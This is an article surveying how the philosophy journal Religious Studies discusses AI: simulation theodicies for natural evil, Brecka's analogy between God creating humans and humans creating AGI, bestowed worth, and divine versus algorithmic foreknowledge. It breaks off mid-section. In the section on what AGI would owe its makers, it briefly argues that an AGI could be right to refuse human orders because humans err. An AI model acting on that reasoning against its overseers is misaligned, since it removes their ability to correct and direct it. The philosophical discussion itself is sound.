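# AI and artificial minds in the journal Religious Studies

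## The journal and its articles on AI

*Religious Studies* is a peer-reviewed journal of the philosophy of religion. Cambridge University Press has published it since 1965, and Yujin Nagasawa, a philosopher at the University of Oklahoma, edits it. Its contributors write mostly about God, faith, worship and suffering, and only occasionally about artificial intelligence (AI), which they usually use as a new case for an old question. In two articles, from 2018 and 2020, philosophers considered whether it would make more sense for a good God to tolerate earthquakes and diseases if our world were a computer simulation. Several short essays published in 2025 grew out of a competition on AI and the philosophy of religion. Later that year, another philosopher argued that a conversation with a chatbot can bring on a mystical experience.

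### Philosophy of religion under another name

The journal's title is misleading, because it publishes philosophy of religion. In Cambridge University Press' *An Interview with Religious Studies Editor Yujin Nagasawa* (2025), Nagasawa says that people often ask about the title. At universities, "religious studies" usually means the empirical study of religions, in which historians, anthropologists and sociologists study what people believe, how they worship and how this affects their lives. A sociologist might count how many people in a town pray and ask why the number is falling. A philosopher of religion would ask whether anyone hears the prayers, whether the idea of an all-powerful being is coherent, and what would make it reasonable to believe in one. Surveys don't settle such questions, so philosophers work mainly by argument. They define terms, work out what follows from a claim, and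 look for counterexamples.

The first editor, H. D. Lewis, a Welsh philosopher at King's College London, wanted a mainly philosophical journal with some room for other disciplines. Nagasawa (2025), in *Religious Studies at 60*, picks out the most-cited article of each decade, and the first two show how the balance shifted. The earliest, published in 1968 by the sociologist Robert Bellah, is hardly philosophy of religion. Bellah argued that modernisation upsets the systems of meaning by which societies live, and that secular ideologies take over where religion fails to adapt. The next, James Rachels's "God and Human Attitudes" (1971), is purely philosophy of religion. Rachels argued that worshipping a being means submitting to it totally, which nobody can do while remaining a morally autonomous agent. He concluded that nothing could deserve worship. Anything that counted as God would have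 to deserve it, so Rachels inferred that there is no God. Because the argument doesn't rely on facts about actual worshippers, a critic has to attack one of its steps. The most obvious is the first, since a believer may deny that worship requires surrendering moral judgement.

By 1994 the philosophers had prevailed, and the journal took the subtitle "An International Journal for the Philosophy of Religion", according to Nagasawa's *Editorial* (2019). The two fields still overlap. In 2025 the journal published a special issue on what Church's *Experimental philosophy of religion* (2025) describes as the use of tools from the human sciences for philosophical ends. An experimental philosopher may, for example, survey people's intuitions about God to test a philosophical claim.

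Stewart Sutherland succeeded Lewis as editor, and Religious Studies (2022) lists Keith Ward, Peter Byrne and Robin Le Poidevin among the other emeritus editors. Mark Wynn succeeded Le Poidevin and edited the journal from 2016 to 2018, with David Efird as co-editor for the last two years. Nagasawa, the present editor, followed in January 2019. The journal began with a single issue in 1965 and has been a quarterly since 1970. It has grown under Nagasawa. University of Birmingham's *Yujin Nagasawa appointed as the editor of Religious Studies* put its output at more than 25 articles a year, and Religious Studies now gives a figure of more than 40. Since August 2025 the publisher has made newly accepted research articles free to read. The founding editorial of 1965 promised "no room for the exploitation of cloudy metaphor", a useful standard for writing about AI, where metaphors of creation, birth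 and godhood come easily.

### The problem of evil

Most authors who write about AI in the journal argue about theism, the belief in one God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Together, these three attributes produce the problem of evil. An all-knowing God would know of every case of suffering, an all-powerful God could prevent it, and a perfectly good God would presumably want to. Yet people and animals suffer. Some philosophers conclude that theism is incompatible with this suffering, while others conclude only that the suffering is strong evidence against theism.

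Theists usually reply that a good being may allow a harm for the sake of a greater good. This reply is harder to make for God than for a human being. A parent may let a doctor hurt a child with a needle because there is no painless way to vaccinate, but an all-powerful God could protect the child without the needle. The good must therefore be one that even God could not obtain without allowing the evil. A theodicy is an explanation of why God would allow evil.

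The best-known theodicy appeals to free will. If God wants creatures who choose freely between right and wrong, God cannot also guarantee that they always choose right, so some will lie and murder. At most, this explains moral evil, the suffering that free creatures cause by doing wrong. It does not obviously explain natural evil, the suffering for which no creature's wrongdoing is responsible. Diseases cause such suffering, as did the earthquake that destroyed much of Lisbon in 1755.

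Madero (2025), in *The algorithm and the almighty*, one of the competition essays, mentions two broader theodicies. Leibniz held that ours is the best of all possible worlds and that its suffering serves a greater good. The twentieth-century philosopher John Hick proposed that suffering exists so that people can develop moral character, a view known as soul-making. Hick's account covers natural evil, since illness can bring out courage in the sick and compassion in those who nurse them. It is a poor explanation for the suffering of an infant who dies before developing any character, unless soul-making continues after death, as Hick believed.

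A theist can also deny that earthquakes and diseases are natural evils. If someone's wrongdoing is behind them, they are moral evils, and the free-will theodicy covers them. Crummett (2020), in *The real advantages of the simulation solution to the problem of natural evil*, compares several theories about who is responsible. On "Fall" theodicies, it is the first human beings, whose disobedience in the Bible damaged the world. On "diabolical" theodicies, it is demons. On the newest theory, the simulation solution that Dainton (2018) proposes in *Natural Evil*, it is the makers of our artificial world. This solution draws on the simulation hypothesis, made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that we live in a computer simulation.

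In the journal's most-cited article of the 2020s so far, Jonathan Chimakonam and Amara Esther Chimakonam reject an assumption behind the problem of evil, that good and evil are simple opposites. They use a three-valued logic rooted in African thought and treat the two as complementary forces in a harmony, so that the contradiction disappears. A theist who still thinks of God as perfectly good in the usual sense would probably feel that this only renames the difficulty.

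A related argument starts from unbelief. J. L. Schellenberg argued in 1993 that a perfectly loving God would not leave people unable to believe through no fault of their own. Schellenberg concluded that the existence of such people is a reason to doubt that such a God exists. Nagasawa counts this argument from divine hiddenness among the most widely discussed in the journal over the past three decades. Like the problem of evil, it rests on a view of what a creator owes its creatures, which is how human beings who build intelligent machines enter the discussion.

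### Minds, souls and the singularity

Whether anyone could build or simulate a mind depends on what a mind is. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state typically results from bodily damage and in turn causes distress, complaint and efforts to get away. A clock can run on springs or quartz, and a mind might likewise run on neurons or silicon. If functionalists are right, a computer with the right organisation would have a mind, and so would the inhabitants of a sufficiently detailed simulation. The standard objection is that a description of causes and effects leaves out what pain feels like.

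Substance dualists take the mind or soul to be an immaterial thing distinct from the body. They have long had difficulty explaining how something immaterial can move an arm, but many religious believers find the view appealing because it makes survival after death easier to understand. Dualism allows that machines and simulated people could have minds, since God could presumably join a soul to a computer as well as to a brain. But dualists deny that engineers could be sure of producing a mind in either case merely by getting the organisation right.

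The journal's authors also write about consciousness in contexts other than machines. In September 2024, the journal published a symposium on Joanna Leidenhag's book *Minding Creation* and panpsychism, the view that mind or something like it is a basic feature of all matter (Religious Studies 2024). One contributor, Philip Goff, asked whether panpsychists should be Christians. A special issue on panpsychism and ideas of God followed in 2026, according to Researcher.Life's *Aims and Scope of Religious Studies*.

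Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human intelligence in every area. The technological singularity, as Madero uses the phrase, is the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and transforms society. The two differ, because a machine could match human intelligence without surpassing it or changing society much. Brecka (2025), in *Creatures and creators*, uses the terms interchangeably, mainly to separate such future machines from large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Brecka also sets aside a stricter meaning of "singularity", an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and gets better at making improvements each time. The loose usage does little harm in an essay about what creators and creatures owe each other, because that question arises as soon as people create another rational being, however fast it goes on to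 improve.

### The Big Question competition

The singularity became a topic in the journal largely because the editors asked about it. In 2024, a year before the journal's sixtieth anniversary, they were planning interviews with well-known philosophers and a new section for panel discussions, which they wanted to open with a subject that would attract notice. In their call for entries, *The Big Question*, they asked in what ways "rapid advancements in artificial intelligence and/or the possibility of the technological singularity" might "challenge or reshape traditional debates in the philosophy of religion".

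Entrants had to answer anonymously in 500 to 1,000 words by 31 October, and could write from any philosophical or religious tradition. A panel from the editorial board, led by Nagasawa, judged the entries. The winner was to receive Cambridge University Press books worth £150, and the journal would publish a selection of entries. Explaining their choice of question, the editors called it one of the most pressing that scholars in the field face. However, its wording assumes that AI changes the old debates, so a sceptic who thought that AI changed very little would have had to argue against the premise.

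Essays labelled "The Big Question" began to appear in the spring of 2025. The journal received Brecka's on 3 April and accepted it on 7 April, perhaps so quickly because the judges had already selected it. Brecka, at the University of Toronto, compares what an AGI would owe its human makers with what human beings owe God. Kimberly Madero, at the University of Colorado Boulder, writes more broadly about prediction, artificial suffering and digital immortality. A third essay, Whitney's *How much like us?* (2025), appeared one issue later. Whitney writes about anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human traits to things that are not human, which affects people's ideas of both chatbots and God.

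The editors had promised to announce the winner by 30 November 2024. None of the three essays mentions a prize. In the September 2025 issue, a one-page note on the competition comes first in the group, followed directly by Brecka's essay. This is weak evidence that Brecka won, since the order may be alphabetical, with Brecka before Madero. The three pages between their essays are enough for another essay of the same length.

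A thousand words is seldom enough to defend an answer, though it leaves room to raise a question properly. Brecka acknowledges this and describes the essay as a programmatic sketch. All three essays are better read as proposals for research than as finished arguments. Dainton and Crummett wrote full-length articles, so they can fairly be held to a stricter standard.

### The articles by date

Lemasters (2024) reviewed Beth Singler's *Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction to the many ways religion and AI are entangled. In *AI-mediated mystical experiences*, Entrekin (2025) argues that a chatbot can prompt a mystical experience much as a guide to meditation can. Cambridge University Press published the article online on 30 October 2025, and PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, lists it as forthcoming in *Religious Studies*.

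Articles often appear online well before they appear in print, so one article can have two dates. Dainton's is dated 2018 but is in the 2020 volume, and Crummett's reply came out online in 2020 and in print in 2021. The table begins with Dainton, but the journal's first five decades may well contain earlier articles on minds and machines.

| First published | Author | Title | Volume, issue and pages |
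|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Dainton | *Natural Evil: the Simulation Solution* | 56:2, 209–230 |
| 2020 | Crummett | *The real advantages of the simulation solution to the problem of natural evil* | 57:4, 618–633 |
| 2024 | Lemasters | Review of Beth Singler, *Religion and Artificial Intelligence* | Online, 1–4 |
| 2025 | Competition note | *The 2024 Big Question Short Essay Competition* | 61:3, 742 |
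| 2025 | Brecka | *Creatures and creators* | 61:3, 743–745 |
| 2025 | Madero | *The algorithm and the almighty* | 61:3, 749–751 |
| 2025 | Whitney | *How much like us?* | 61:4, 972–974 |
| 2025 | Entrekin | *AI-mediated mystical experiences* | Online, 30 October |

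## The simulation hypothesis as an explanation of natural evil

### Bostrom's argument

Blaming earthquakes on whoever built our world assumes that worlds can be built. The best-known reason to take this possibility seriously comes from outside the philosophy of religion. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, imagines a "posthuman" civilisation that has most of the technology the laws of physics allow and could run ancestor-simulations, which reproduce the whole mental history of humankind on a computer. Bostrom estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. For 100 billion people living 50 years each, that comes to roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations. (Bostrom's printed total is ten times smaller, apparently by mistake, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations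 a second, so it could simulate all of that history in well under a thousandth of a second.

Suppose that one civilisation in 1,000 runs a million ancestor-simulations. There are then, on average, 1,000 simulated histories for every real one. If each history contains about the same number of people, 1,000 out of every 1,001 observers like us (about 99.9%) are simulated. In general, if a fraction f of civilisations run N simulations each, the simulated share is fN / (fN + 1). When N is a million, the share is a half or less only if at most one civilisation in a million runs simulations.

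Because N could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation.

Bostrom doesn't say which, and suggests dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three.

The argument assumes that simulated people would be conscious. Bostrom needs only a modest form of functionalism, on which copying the brain's computations in enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse, would produce experience. The argument also assumes that if 99.9% of observers are simulated, and nothing suggests which group you belong to, you should be 99.9% confident that you are simulated. Bostrom compares this to a gene with no noticeable effects. If you know only that a certain percentage of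 people carry it, that percentage is your chance of carrying it. A theist may reject the comparison, arguing that the suffering around us is evidence about who made our world.

Bostrom mentions the problem of evil only in passing. He suggests that simulators could give people false memories of suffering, so perhaps nobody has ever suffered. He calls this idea farfetched and adds that nobody could seriously believe it while in pain.

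### Dainton's solution

Dainton accepts that the suffering is real and blames the makers of our world for it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The God of theism exists.
2. Such a God would not directly create a world with as much natural evil as ours seems to contain.
3. So someone other than God made our world.
4. Beings with advanced technology could make a world like ours, and they are more plausible culprits than demons.
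5. Such beings would be free and imperfect, and God allows free beings to do wrong.
6. So the apparent natural evils of our world probably result from its makers' choices, and the free-will theodicy covers them.

Dainton compares our situation to the violence in the *Grand Theft Auto* video games, for which the designers are responsible. But for this to explain natural evil, the makers of our simulation must have done something wrong, since harm they caused innocently would still be natural evil. Crummett suggests that they were malicious or reckless. Perhaps they didn't realise that we would be conscious, but they must have known there was a risk.

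The argument depends mainly on its second premise. A theist who accepts that premise and thinks artificial worlds are possible has a strong reason to believe in one, without counting simulations as Bostrom does. Dainton calls this a "turbocharged" version of Bostrom's argument. A theist who thinks soul-making adequately explains disease can reject the premise. Dainton allows that even the original, unsimulated world may contain some natural evil for the sake of soul-making, so the disagreement is partly about how much natural evil soul-making can justify.

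An artificial world need not run entirely on a computer. Dainton distinguishes three types:

| Type | How the world works | Does it need conscious machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A computer produces both the people's minds and their surroundings | Yes |
| Type 2 | A computer feeds experiences to biological brains, as in *The Matrix* | No |
| Type 3 | Engineers build a physical world, perhaps in miniature, whose inhabitants take it for the natural one | No |

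A machine has to produce consciousness only in a Type 1 world, since in a Type 2 world brains produce it as they ordinarily do. Dainton's example is a twenty-second-century child who spends a history lesson living as an adult of our time, with no memory of any other life. Even a substance dualist could accept this possibility, since dualists grant that what happens in the brain affects what the soul perceives.

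These alternatives also have weaknesses. Crummett notes that Bostrom's statistics are most compelling for minds run on computers. Programs are presumably easy to copy, but a Type 2 world needs a brain for every person and every animal that suffers. A Type 3 world raises a harder question about who is to blame. If its builders use ordinary matter, the laws that make cells turn cancerous are still God's laws, and the builders have merely put people where those laws will hurt them. Dainton leaves open whether the original world avoids such harms through different laws, better starting conditions or occasional divine help.

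Dainton also claims that theists who are certain that God exists, but find the other theodicies weak, have reason to become less sceptical of machine consciousness. If computers could be conscious, the simulation solution would explain natural evil.

This inference can be sound, though it may look like wishful thinking. Suppose the believer gives machine consciousness a one-in-ten chance, and thinks that God would be ten times as likely to allow a world as bad as ours if machines can be conscious as if they can't. After taking the world's evils into account, the believer should then raise that chance to slightly more than a half.

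Types 2 and 3, however, undercut the second figure. If wired-up brains or built planets explain natural evil just as well, a world like ours is not much more likely with conscious machines than without them. The more Dainton protects his solution from doubts about machine minds, the less reason believers have to give up those doubts. Some believers also hold that only God can make a soul, on the same religious authority as their belief in God, so they cannot easily revise one belief without revising the other. Believers who are not certain that God exists could instead become less confident of it.

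### Believing in God from inside a simulation

Many people believe in God because of things in this world, such as its scriptures, history and apparent design. If this world is a kind of fiction, those reasons look worthless. The simulation solution then seems to defend God's goodness by removing the grounds for believing that God exists.

Dainton replies that most of the familiar arguments for God's existence survive. The ontological argument, which tries to derive God's existence from the idea of the greatest conceivable being, relies on reasoning alone, so its strength is the same in a simulation. The cosmological argument, that there must be an ultimate reason why anything exists, now leads through the programmers to whatever created their world. Torturing an innocent person is wrong whether the victim's body is real or simulated, so anyone who thinks that objective morality requires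 God can still think so. The design argument changes more, because our immediate designers are not divine. Theists no longer have to explain why God would design bodies with flaws such as bad backs. The laws of the original world must still allow technology that can produce whole worlds, and some theists may take that as evidence of God's design.

Scripture is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Dainton points out that a simulation can closely resemble the original world, so biblical events may have counterparts in that world, except for those involving natural evils that it lacks. These exceptions matter to a Christian because Jesus spends much of the Gospels healing the sick. Dainton shows that someone already convinced of the Bible can hold a consistent set of beliefs, but this consistency is no reason to think that the programmers copied the right parts.

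Dainton also argues that God could reach simulated people through religious experience. This is hard to reconcile with a suggestion in one of the article's footnotes that the solution explains divine hiddenness, because our world's makers are responsible for hiding God. If God can easily reach people this way, the makers' choices don't explain why so many never have such an experience.

### Johnson's unpalatable conclusion

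Johnson (2011), in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, had already argued that many theists are committed to something like Dainton's view, but he presented this as a problem for them. He was criticising theists who can't explain natural evil and say they don't need to, because they already know that God exists. Johnson (2012), in *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part III*, grants them this knowledge and gives an analogy. A neighbour, Caleb, is accused of murdering an infant, and the evidence is overwhelming. If you somehow knew for certain that Caleb was incapable of such an act, you could still believe he was innocent without explaining the evidence away.

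But the knowledge has a price. Johnson thinks that three claims conflict:

- God exists.
- God designed the physical universe and its laws.
- Natural disasters are a direct result of those laws.

These theists won't give up the first claim, and science supports the third, so they must give up the second. In *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part I*, Johnson (2012) concludes that someone else designed our universe and that it is most likely a computer simulation. Johnson estimates the chance of a simulation at 20% by treating five possibilities as equally likely: we will one day create a simulated world, or technical limits, ethical objections, loss of interest or extinction will prevent it. The figure depends on how one divides the possibilities, but Johnson needs only the weaker claim that a simulation is more likely than other sceptical scenarios, such as a dream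 or an evil demon.

Dainton agrees that many theists will dislike the conclusion, at least initially, but says their final verdict should depend on how seriously they take natural evil and whether they have a better explanation. The idea has a precedent in Basilides, a second-century Gnostic who taught that lesser powers had made a descending series of 365 heavens, with our world in the lowest. Mainstream Christians called such teaching heresy, which lends some support to Johnson's point.

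### Demons and the Fall

Crummett uses the term "subsumption theodicy" for any theodicy that reclassifies apparent natural evils as moral evils, and asks whether the simulation solution improves on older ones that appeal to demons and the Fall.

Dainton rejects demons as an explanation of natural evil because science explains it without them. Movements of the Earth's crust cause earthquakes, and micro-organisms cause infections. Crummett replies that this misses the best version of the theory, which the philosopher Alvin Plantinga takes from Bruno Webb. On this version, demons disordered nature itself long ago, and earthquakes now follow from natural causes. A geologist could accept the whole scientific account and still wonder why nature works so dangerously. The simulation solution relies on the same distinction, since its programmers set up how nature works rather than triggering individual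 earthquakes.

On Webb's account, our world is the result of a struggle between good and evil spirits. Crummett's own objection, the precision problem, is that such a struggle would be extremely unlikely to produce a universe suited to life yet very different from what either side wanted. Many physicists and philosophers think that life depends on very precise physical conditions. By one estimate, changing the strength of gravity by one part in 10⁶⁰ would have prevented life. Crummett compares the struggle to two people fighting over a radio with twelve dials, each with a hundred settings. Only about five of the 10²⁴ combinations pick up a broadcast, and these lie far apart. If the two people want different stations, one of them might win, or they might end up with static, but they would be extremely unlikely to land on a third station that neither wanted.

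If the demons had no opposition, it is puzzling that the world isn't worse. Simulators avoid both difficulties, because they could have designed exactly the world they wanted without being either kind or cruel. They have this advantage partly because the theory includes so few claims about them. Someone who attributes natural evil to spirits could likewise propose one indifferent spirit who worked alone, though it would hardly resemble the Satan of tradition.

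The "diabolical problem" is that many theists have religious reasons to doubt that suitable demons exist. In one Jewish tradition, Satan is a kind of prosecutor who works for God. In the Quran, Satan falls by refusing to bow to Adam, which is too late to explain the suffering of animals before human beings existed. The simulation solution needs no demons, but it needs an artificial world, and Crummett admits that many more people reject that. Crummett doesn't try to decide which is less plausible, but notes that Bostrom's argument gives the simulation hypothesis some independent support.

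Timing is also a problem for theories that blame the Fall, because animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before there were people to sin. Crummett considers three attempts to get round this "historical problem":

- In 1857 Philip Gosse proposed that God had created a young world with signs of age, just as a newly created oak would have growth rings. But a world doesn't need fossils in the way that an oak needs rings, and genetics, geology and cosmology all point to the same long history.
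- William Dembski suggests that God foresaw human sin and put suffering into nature in advance, as justice and as a warning. The suffering falls on babies and animals who have done nothing wrong. And because it came before human beings, people naturally conclude that they did not cause it.
- Hud Hudson describes how God could have moved the first sinners from the world of Genesis into a new one with the past that science describes. Hudson offers this only to show that Genesis and science could both be true. Used as a theodicy, it would leave unexplained why God would add all that prehistoric suffering.

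There is also a "connection problem". It is hard to see why human disobedience would lead to animals eating each other. If God made nature so fragile that one sin could ruin it, the design looks flawed, and if God imposed the damage as punishment, it harms the innocent. The simulation hypothesis avoids this problem because it is clear how someone who builds a dangerous world causes suffering in it.

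Crummett concludes only that the simulation solution has serious advantages over its main rivals of this kind and deserves attention. The article doesn't survey objections to the solution or evaluate it overall.

### Later replies

Brian Cutter and Philip Swenson take up some of those objections in *The Omission Theodicy* (2025), which circulates as a draft. The essay won the 2025 Sanders Prize in Philosophy of Religion, which includes publication in *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of Religion* (Daily Nous, *2025 Sanders Prize in Philosophy of Religion to Cutter & Swenson*).

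Their first worry is scepticism. A historian who wanted to study the early twenty-first century might start a simulation shortly before it and switch it off in 2030, in which case much of what we believe about the past and future is false. This weakens Crummett's claim that the simulation solution avoids the historical problem. The solution avoids it only if the programmers ran the simulation through the prehistoric ages. If they started late, they planted the fossils, as Gosse thought God had, although we don't expect programmers to be as honest as God.

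Cutter and Swenson also think that the solution weakens the doctrine that God created our universe. The programmers may themselves be simulated, so there could be many levels of simulation between God and us. A theist might answer that people have parents and are still God's creatures, but parents, unlike the programmers, don't write the laws of nature for their children.

Cutter and Swenson propose that natural evil is due to beings who failed to prevent it, rather than to simulators. Perhaps God gave angels the job of steering evolution away from disease and predation, and they abandoned it. Or perhaps an advanced alien civilisation could have helped and chose not to. This theory doesn't compete with scientific explanations, and it predicts that suffering will strike good and bad people alike, as it would under a negligent government. The simulation solution does equally well on that point,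 since indifferent programmers would produce much the same pattern.

Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, reverses the argument and treats suffering as evidence that we are not in a simulation. Simulators would know nearly everything about their simulation and could change nearly anything in it. Facal argues that they would probably also be kind, because only a cooperative civilisation could build a simulation, and cooperative species tend to widen their moral concern, as humans did when they abolished slavery and began to protect animals. Simulators with this knowledge, power and kindness would not create a world with suffering like ours.

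Cooperation is weak evidence of kindness, since factory farms also take a great deal of it. Even if most capable civilisations were kind, we could still be simulated. In the worked case above, if 99 out of every 100 refused to run simulations like ours, there would still be ten simulated histories for every real one, and about 91% of observers like us would be simulated.

Facal's argument and Dainton's can nevertheless both be right, because the same suffering can make a simulation less likely for an atheist and more likely for a theist who accepts Dainton's second premise. The atheist compares simulators with unguided nature, which we would expect to produce indiscriminate suffering, whereas the theist compares them with a perfectly good creator, whom we would not expect to produce it.

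### Why would God permit the simulators?

Schwitzgebel (2024) points out in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* that if we live in a simulation, the world's badness would seem to reflect its makers' cruelty or callous disregard. A theist then has to explain why God lets such people make worlds. God could have chosen laws of nature that prevent anyone from creating conscious beings artificially, or could shut down the cruel simulations.

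Dainton replies that the laws of nature already allow technologies that cause enormous suffering, and that most simulated lives may be well worth living. The University of Liverpool's *If our reality is a video game* (2020), an essay for general readers, appeals to the usual principle that God generally does not interfere with free choices or their consequences.

But a murderer may kill several people, while the maker of a simulated world can decide whether billions get cancer. People who can't build worlds still choose freely between right and wrong, so a theist has to explain why letting anyone build them is so valuable.

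Cutter and Swenson face the same question about their angels. They suggest that great responsibility is valuable in itself, and that loving relationships between the angels and those in their care might last forever. Simulators who hide from the people they create don't seem to want such a relationship. Cutter and Swenson also observe that responsibility is worth little to someone who doesn't understand what is at stake, such as a five-year-old in charge of nuclear weapons. They use this point against theories of the Fall, but it also applies to Crummett's reckless programmers, who don't realise that their creations can feel. Deliberately cruel programmers would understand the stakes, but God would then have knowingly left billions of people at their mercy.

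Type 1 worlds raise a further difficulty for substance dualists. If only God can provide a soul, the programmers cannot produce a conscious victim without God's help, so God would be doing more than permitting their wrongdoing.

The simulation solution does give the theist a free agent to blame for natural evil, which seemed to have none. This helps a theist who already thinks that freedom justified God in permitting genocide, since the same justification might extend to earthquakes and disease. Anyone who finds it inadequate for genocide will find it no better for natural evil, where the freedom of a few programmers has to outweigh the suffering of everyone who has ever been ill.

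## Human beings as creators of artificial minds

### Brecka's analogy

If the makers of a world are responsible for the suffering in it, people who build artificial minds may one day bear a similar responsibility. Brecka argues that creating AGI would be the closest humanity has come, and perhaps ever could come, to God's creation of human beings. If creating someone gives rise to duties between God and human beings, it should also do so between human beings and AGI. A philosopher can therefore test a claim about God by asking whether it still seems right when people are the creators.

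Many believers do base duties to God on creation. Brecka's essay opens with a verse from the Book of Revelation that calls God worthy of glory and honour, "for you created all things". Applied to worship, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. If creatures owe their creator worship simply for creating them, AGI would owe us worship.
2. AGI would not owe us worship.
3. So creatures do not owe their creator worship simply for creating them.

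The argument is valid, but the second premise is an intuition about beings nobody has met, and Brecka says only that it would provide some evidence. A reader could also keep the link between creation and worship and accept that AGI should worship us, which Brecka calls a novel view. Believers may deny that AGI should worship people because the Bible forbids worshipping anyone but God. They have then already assumed that God is a special case, so their intuition is not independent evidence about what makes God worthy of worship.

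Parents create children, and nobody thinks that children should worship them. But parents don't design their children, so we still need AGI for this test. Luck (2026), in *Does a world created by God have more bestowed worth?*, points to the genetic lottery as a reason to think that parents lack God's kind of authorship. Locke made a similar point in 1689 when he denied that fathers own their children, on the grounds that a father doesn't know how to make a living body. Engineers would choose much more about an AGI. But if they trained it as they train today's language models, they would set goals and supply data without choosing each trait, which would put them somewhere between parents and God.

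### What AGI would owe its makers

A theist can reply that God deserves worship for being perfect, which human beings are not. This explains why AGI shouldn't worship us, but the theist has then accepted Brecka's conclusion, because the reason for worship is now perfection rather than creation, and a perfect being who had created nothing would deserve worship too.

The theist could instead appeal to creation from nothing. Engineers rearrange existing silicon, electricity and human writing. According to theists, God made the engineers and the materials for all of these, so AGI would owe its worship to God, as we do. This reply still links worship to creation, but only for the ultimate source of everything, so someone who accepts it can no longer say that creators as such deserve worship.

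Some philosophers hold that God may command us because God made us and so has something like property rights over us, an idea that Brecka tentatively traces to Locke. But if a company built a rational being and claimed to own it, many people would call that slavery. One could answer that the company used materials God had made, whereas God used none, but the wrongness of slavery doesn't seem to depend on where the slave's materials came from. If slavery is wrong because the slave is a rational being, the objection applies to divine ownership as well.

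A creature's duty to obey its creator need not depend on ownership. The creator's goodness and knowledge matter far more than whether it made the creature. A creature has good reason to obey a creator who is never mistaken or malicious, but human beings are often mistaken and sometimes malicious. An AGI could therefore be right to refuse our orders even if we would be wrong to refuse God's.

Gratitude carries over best from God's creation of humans to humans' creation of AI. We thank a cook who didn't grow the vegetables, so it hardly matters that humans don't create from nothing. Gratitude depends more on whether the creature's life is good and why the creator gave it. Theists usually understand God as needing nothing and creating out of generosity. A company would more likely build an AGI to work for it, so the AGI might reasonably be less grateful.

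### What its makers would owe AGI

Brecka also asks whether we would have to promote an AGI's well-being. Parents have such a duty to their children, and an AGI might depend on its makers even more. Theists believe God keeps the world in existence from moment to moment, and a company that ran an AGI on its own computers would sustain it in a similar way. This dependence seems to add to the company's duties, since the company could end or ruin the AGI's life at any time.

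If creators owe their creatures well-being, God owes it to us. This makes the problem of evil more serious, because a God who let people suffer without good reason would be failing in a duty to each of them as well as lacking kindness. Engineers might cause an AGI distress because they couldn't avoid it or didn't notice it, but God has neither excuse. God could, however, have reasons for allowing suffering that we cannot see, a defence that engineers could not plausibly offer.

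The philosopher Mark Murphy, whom Brecka cites, argues that a perfect being has no "requiring reasons" to promote human well-being. God may have reasons to help us, but God doesn't have to act on them. Brecka infers that if God has no duty as a creator to promote our well-being, we would have none to promote AGI's. This doesn't follow if God is exempt because God is perfect, since we are not perfect. Even if it did follow, we would be free only of a creator's special duty, and engineers would still have the ordinary duty not to torment anything that can suffer.

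The analogy also applies to divine hiddenness, which Brecka mentions only briefly. A company might give an AGI a pleasant life but conceal that anyone made it. If the company owes the AGI the truth, it is harder to see why a loving God would leave sincere people in doubt. Theists sometimes say that doubt leaves people free to choose faith, but the company would not have that reason for hiding the truth.

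### Whether a maker adds to a creature's worth

Brecka's last question is whether AGI would be more valuable because people had created it. This question comes from the axiology of theism, in which philosophers ask whether it would be good if God existed. In *Our lives go better in a world created by God*, Ballard (2025) argues that God's existence would greatly improve our prospects for a meaningful life, because God would confer value on the world by creating and sustaining it.

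Ballard's example is an old sketch on your wall that turns out to be by Leonardo da Vinci. The drawing is no more beautiful than before, but you now have reason to think it worthier, and not just because it would sell for more. Ballard calls this extra value "bestowed worth". It increases with the greatness of whoever bestows it, so nobody could bestow as much as a perfect God.

By the same reasoning, Brecka suggests, an AGI made by people might be more valuable than a natural equivalent, which would be a reason to make one. Readers who doubt this may want to reconsider Ballard's claim. Ballard can avoid the conclusion, however, because the bestower must have "great goodness", which God has and the staff of an AI company may not. Ballard also allows that Hitler may have tarnished his own paintings by association, so bad makers might reduce an AGI's worth.

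Luck has two objections to Ballard, and both would favour human creators. In the first, a genie instantly makes Aladdin as good a painter as da Vinci. Luck thinks that Aladdin's portraits would have no bestowed worth, because his skill is not an achievement, and proposes this formula:

bestowed worth = the creator's goodness × the effort it took to become that good

A perfect God never had to make an effort to become good, so the formula multiplies God's goodness by zero. Engineers who had struggled to become very good people would then bestow more worth on their AGI than God bestows on us. Ballard could say that this absurd result counts against the formula. Luck accepts that one can reverse the argument this way, but finds it harder to believe that Aladdin's painting is as worthy as da Vinci's.

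Luck's other objection is that a sketch by both da Vinci and Raphael would be worthier than one by da Vinci alone. If the goodness of co-creators adds up, infinitely many near-gods could match God, even if each lacked some trivial power, such as creating a tin of baked beans. An AGI would have many co-creators too, especially if we counted everyone whose writing it had learned from.

Luck ends by questioning whether a being's worth depends on who made it. Of two otherwise identical babies, one has saints for parents and the other has sinners, yet it seems wrong to say that the first is worth more. Luck allows that the comparison may be unfair to God, because parents don't shape their children deliberately. AGI would be a better test, since its makers would shape it far more deliberately. If a charity and a criminal gang built identical AGIs, hurting the gang's would be just as wrong as hurting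 the charity's. Perhaps the two AGIs still differ in bestowed worth, as the sketches do, but then bestowed worth has little to do with how we should treat anyone.

### Prediction and divine foreknowledge

Madero asks about God's knowledge as well as God's role as creator. She writes, without giving figures, that AI predicts human behaviour with increasing accuracy. She then asks what would distinguish God's omniscience from "algorithmic foreknowledge" if the predictions became precise enough.

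Unlike God, a model that predicts human choices can be wrong. Suppose a model predicts each of your choices with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets 20 choices in a row right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and for 100 choices it is less than 1%. Even a model with 99.9% accuracy would have only about a 37% chance of getting 1,000 choices in a row right, and people make far more choices than that.

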